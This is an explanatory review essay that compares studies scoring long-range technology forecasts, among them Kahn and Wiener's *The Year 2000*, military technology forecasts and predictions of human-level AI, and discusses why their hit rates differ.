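In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 45% of these forecasts were hits, based on ratings by eight experts from industry and universities. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the method. The experts rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it might still happen, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as a hit if its average rating was 2 or lower.

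Under this strict rule, a forecast failed even if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, because the average was 2.125. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked whether 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense came true on time. They counted a forecast as on time if it was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, compared with 14% of longer ones.

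Muehlhauser then commissioned a larger study from the same research firm, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). It applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, about population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Overall, 35% were hits, including 12 of the 32 taken from *The Year 2000*.

The 30% margin allows large errors at long horizons. One forecast in the study, made in 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The margin for a 28-year forecast is 8.4 years, so this one counts as a hit, although it overestimated the rise by about a quarter.

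The highest scores come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The study took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of 1991 to 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A forecast counted as entirely true if any country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts earned partial credit. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) puts the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

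| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counts as a hit | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 on technology | 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 on technology | Up to 20 years | Happens within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects | 10 years or more | The same, or within the forecaster's own range | 35% |
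| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 years | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% or better |

The 14% and 76% figures are compatible because the two tests treat early arrivals differently. Suppose a 1995 forecast predicted a weapon for 2020, but armies already had it in 2005. The forecast passes Kott and Perconti's test but fails the 30% rule, because the weapon came 15 years early and the rule allows an error of only 7.5 years, which is 30% of the 25-year forecast horizon.

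### Computing against everything else

Three of these studies found that forecasts about computers were the most accurate. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included defense, aerospace, health and materials. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were much more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have a physical effect.

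Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communications already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost. Cheaper parts also made experiments cheaper, so more people could contribute improvements, which kept the trends going. He advises forecasters to look for such trends.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a compatible explanation. They distinguish progress by grind, which comes from applying enough work and money, from progress by insight, which needs a new idea that nobody knows how to date in advance. Grind moves at a fairly steady pace because the efforts of many engineers average out, and the paper's ultimate example is Moore's law.

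It's hard to tell how much this advice would have helped in 1967. Aircraft speeds had also been rising for decades, and the trend ended within ten years. Albright's condition that costs must also fall might have ruled out the aircraft trend, but he chose that condition after seeing which field had done well. The three studies also all cover decades in which chips improved quickly, so their results are closer to one success than to three independent ones.

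### Does accuracy fall with horizon?

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy dropped steeply after ten years, but Mullins found no such drop, with hit rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Mullins's sample has no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it can't rule out a drop during the first decade. The two studies do conflict about longer forecasts, because 37% of Mullins's technology forecasts were hits, compared with 14% in the earlier study. The most likely reason is that they scored different documents, and hit rates in Mullins's sample ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the document.

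The 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by up to three years and a 30-year forecast by up to nine, so equal hit rates don't imply equal precision. But among the forecasts that came true, Mullins found no clear tendency for the error in years to grow with the forecast horizon.

Some longer forecasts have done reasonably well. Kott and Perconti describe a study in which forecasters judged in 1981 whether 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years, and got 13 right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Muehlhauser checked the psychologist Philip Tetlock's published scores for political forecasts, which covered shorter periods, and found that accuracy had declined toward chance, but by less than he had assumed. People often cite Tetlock for the stronger claim that expert predictions are little better than chance after five years.

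Forecasts therefore probably become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, as they did in the hindcasts of solar and other costs, but these studies don't show how quickly. Measuring that would require asking the same people to forecast the same technologies over several horizons.

### Trends and experts

Forecasts that extended measured trends did better than expert opinion in both studies that compared them. In Mullins's sample, 48% of quantitative trend forecasts were hits, compared with 16% of expert forecasts. In an earlier study that Mullins cites, quantitative forecasts became less accurate when experts reviewed and adjusted them.

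The size of the gap depends on very few documents, though. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the research organization RAND. Most of the trend forecasts came from a NASA report on space and a United Nations report on city populations. NASA's forecasts scored 68%, and without them the trend forecasts drop to 38%, the same as forecasts from computer models. The subjects also differed in ways that could affect accuracy. City populations change slowly and governments count them, whereas RAND's experts had to predict when things like "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive. Forecasters can only extrapolate trends in things that have already been measured, and those may be easier to forecast by any method.

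Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's figures don't support the conclusion about experts, because only a third of the expert forecasts in that sample had come true at any date, compared with two thirds of the trend forecasts.

Experts have done especially badly at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues analyzed 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date. They couldn't compute a hit rate because human-level AI hadn't arrived, so they examined how the dates were distributed. The dates were scattered over many decades and showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years among experts and 27 among everyone else. Over a third of all predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years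 away, regardless of when they were made. The speech researchers in Moore's surveys similarly tended to make predictions ten years out.

Research on expertise gives a reason to expect that experts will predict human-level AI poorly. Experts judge well when they face the same kind of task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI does it once and may not live to see the result. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking experts to build a simple model and forecasting from it, since its parts can be checked separately.

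Credentials were also a poor guide to who would forecast well. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, had between them built computers and founded information theory. They expected to make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language and form concepts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in the field, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade. But he also claimed that computers couldn't cope with the ambiguity of human language, and that claim looks much weaker now than it did in 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues praised him.

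### Too early or too late?

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. This result leaves out many of the worst errors. Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis whose events had a known date. If an event forecast for 2000 still hasn't happened, the forecast was at least 26 years too early, but it isn't counted in the average.

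Nineteen of the RAND experts' forecasts came true, on average six years sooner than predicted. Judged by these alone, the experts were too pessimistic. But about twice as many forecasts have not come true, and on those the experts were apparently too optimistic.

Errors within a field also tend to run in the same direction. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), a look back at Kahn and Wiener's work, the economist John Kay wrote that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics. According to Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), many of the major studies of the previous 50 years overestimated American energy use in 2000 because they made too little allowance for surprises. Such errors may balance out across many fields,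 but that doesn't help someone who needs a forecast for one of them.

### What distorts the scores

Vague wording is the most common problem in scoring forecasts. RAND's experts predicted in 1964 that a "central data storage facility" with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If this means something like the internet, the date it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. The experts also predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team assumed it had misunderstood that forecast. Of the forecasts the team scored, 41% needed moderate or heavy interpretation. It left out over 300 others, mostly for lack of time or reliable information. Kott and Perconti dropped vague forecasts before scoring, which made the scoring cleaner but limited their result to forecasters'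 clearer statements.

Graders differ even when they are experts with no obvious stake in the answer. Seven of Kott and Perconti's assessors graded the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and six called it half true while one called it false. Kott and Perconti settled such disagreements themselves, giving extra weight to whoever knew the subject best. A more general weakness of their study is that army scientists graded forecasts about army technology for Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the army's research laboratory and concluded that such forecasts are useful for managing research. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a hostile panel would probably have given lower ones, just as Kurzweil's graders scored his forecasts lower than he did.

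Most forecasters also give no probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. A forecaster who is right half the time did well if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly if they claimed 90%. Kahn and Wiener came close to giving probabilities when they described 25 additional, less likely innovations as even bets "give or take a factor of five", which means chances of between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of their main 100 innovations a chance of more than 83%.

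The Brier score shows how costly that confidence was. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. With p at 0.83 and 45% of the forecasts right,

0.45 × (0.83 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.83 − 0)² = 0.39

Giving every forecast a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Even if Albright's strict rule missed some successes and 60% of the forecasts really came true, Kahn and Wiener would still have scored worse, at 0.29.

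Easy forecasts raise a hit rate without showing skill. The "pervasive business use of computers" was one of the best-rated forecasts in Albright's study, but many large companies already used computers in 1967. Correcting for this requires a baseline, such as a poll from the time or a simple extension of the trend, and nobody collected one for *The Year 2000*. Mullins used random dates as a baseline and calculated that they would be hits 21% of the time. Although Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, the experts scored 17% in the sample used for that comparison. The test failed to show that they were worse than guessing, which is not evidence that they were better. Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-date baseline convincing.

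Finally, people remember the forecasts that seem most wrong or most right. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of a ten-person plane, "There will never be a bigger plane built." In 2014 newspapers celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 forecasts for that year, but Kott and Perconti know of no one who has scored them systematically. Ordinary forecasts that were half right or slightly late mostly disappear from the record unless someone collects all the forecasts.

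### Why long-range forecasting is still largely untested

Muehlhauser wanted to learn whether forecasts of ten years or more are accurate enough to rely on. In 2019, after at least three years of looking into the question, he concluded that the existing studies, including the one he had commissioned, could tell him very little. Besides vague wording, missing probabilities and missing baselines, he gives four reasons:

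- Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources gave no figures for exactly that year.
- Forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy. He found no sign that the people behind the best-known long-range studies, or their funders, had ever checked the results.
- The studies were not controlled experiments, so when one method does better than another, nobody can be sure that the method was the cause.
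- Past forecasts may be too different from the ones a reader cares about. Forecasters today can train themselves to state realistic probabilities, which few did in 1967.

Some forecasters would say they weren't aiming for accuracy. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although their book contains hundreds of statements that read like predictions. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. That may be true of a scenario meant to make planners think, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to trust a predicted date.

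The best test would have several groups forecast the same precise questions by different methods and then wait at least ten years. Tetlock's studies come closest. In one, experts answered questions about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts come due in 2026. Tetlock and colleagues published further results in 2023, but few of the questions concern technology.

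One reader in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a discussion of the review on the website LessWrong, objected that people keep treating the feasibility of long-range forecasting as a single yes-or-no question. Albright's scores support the objection because they differ between computing and other fields.
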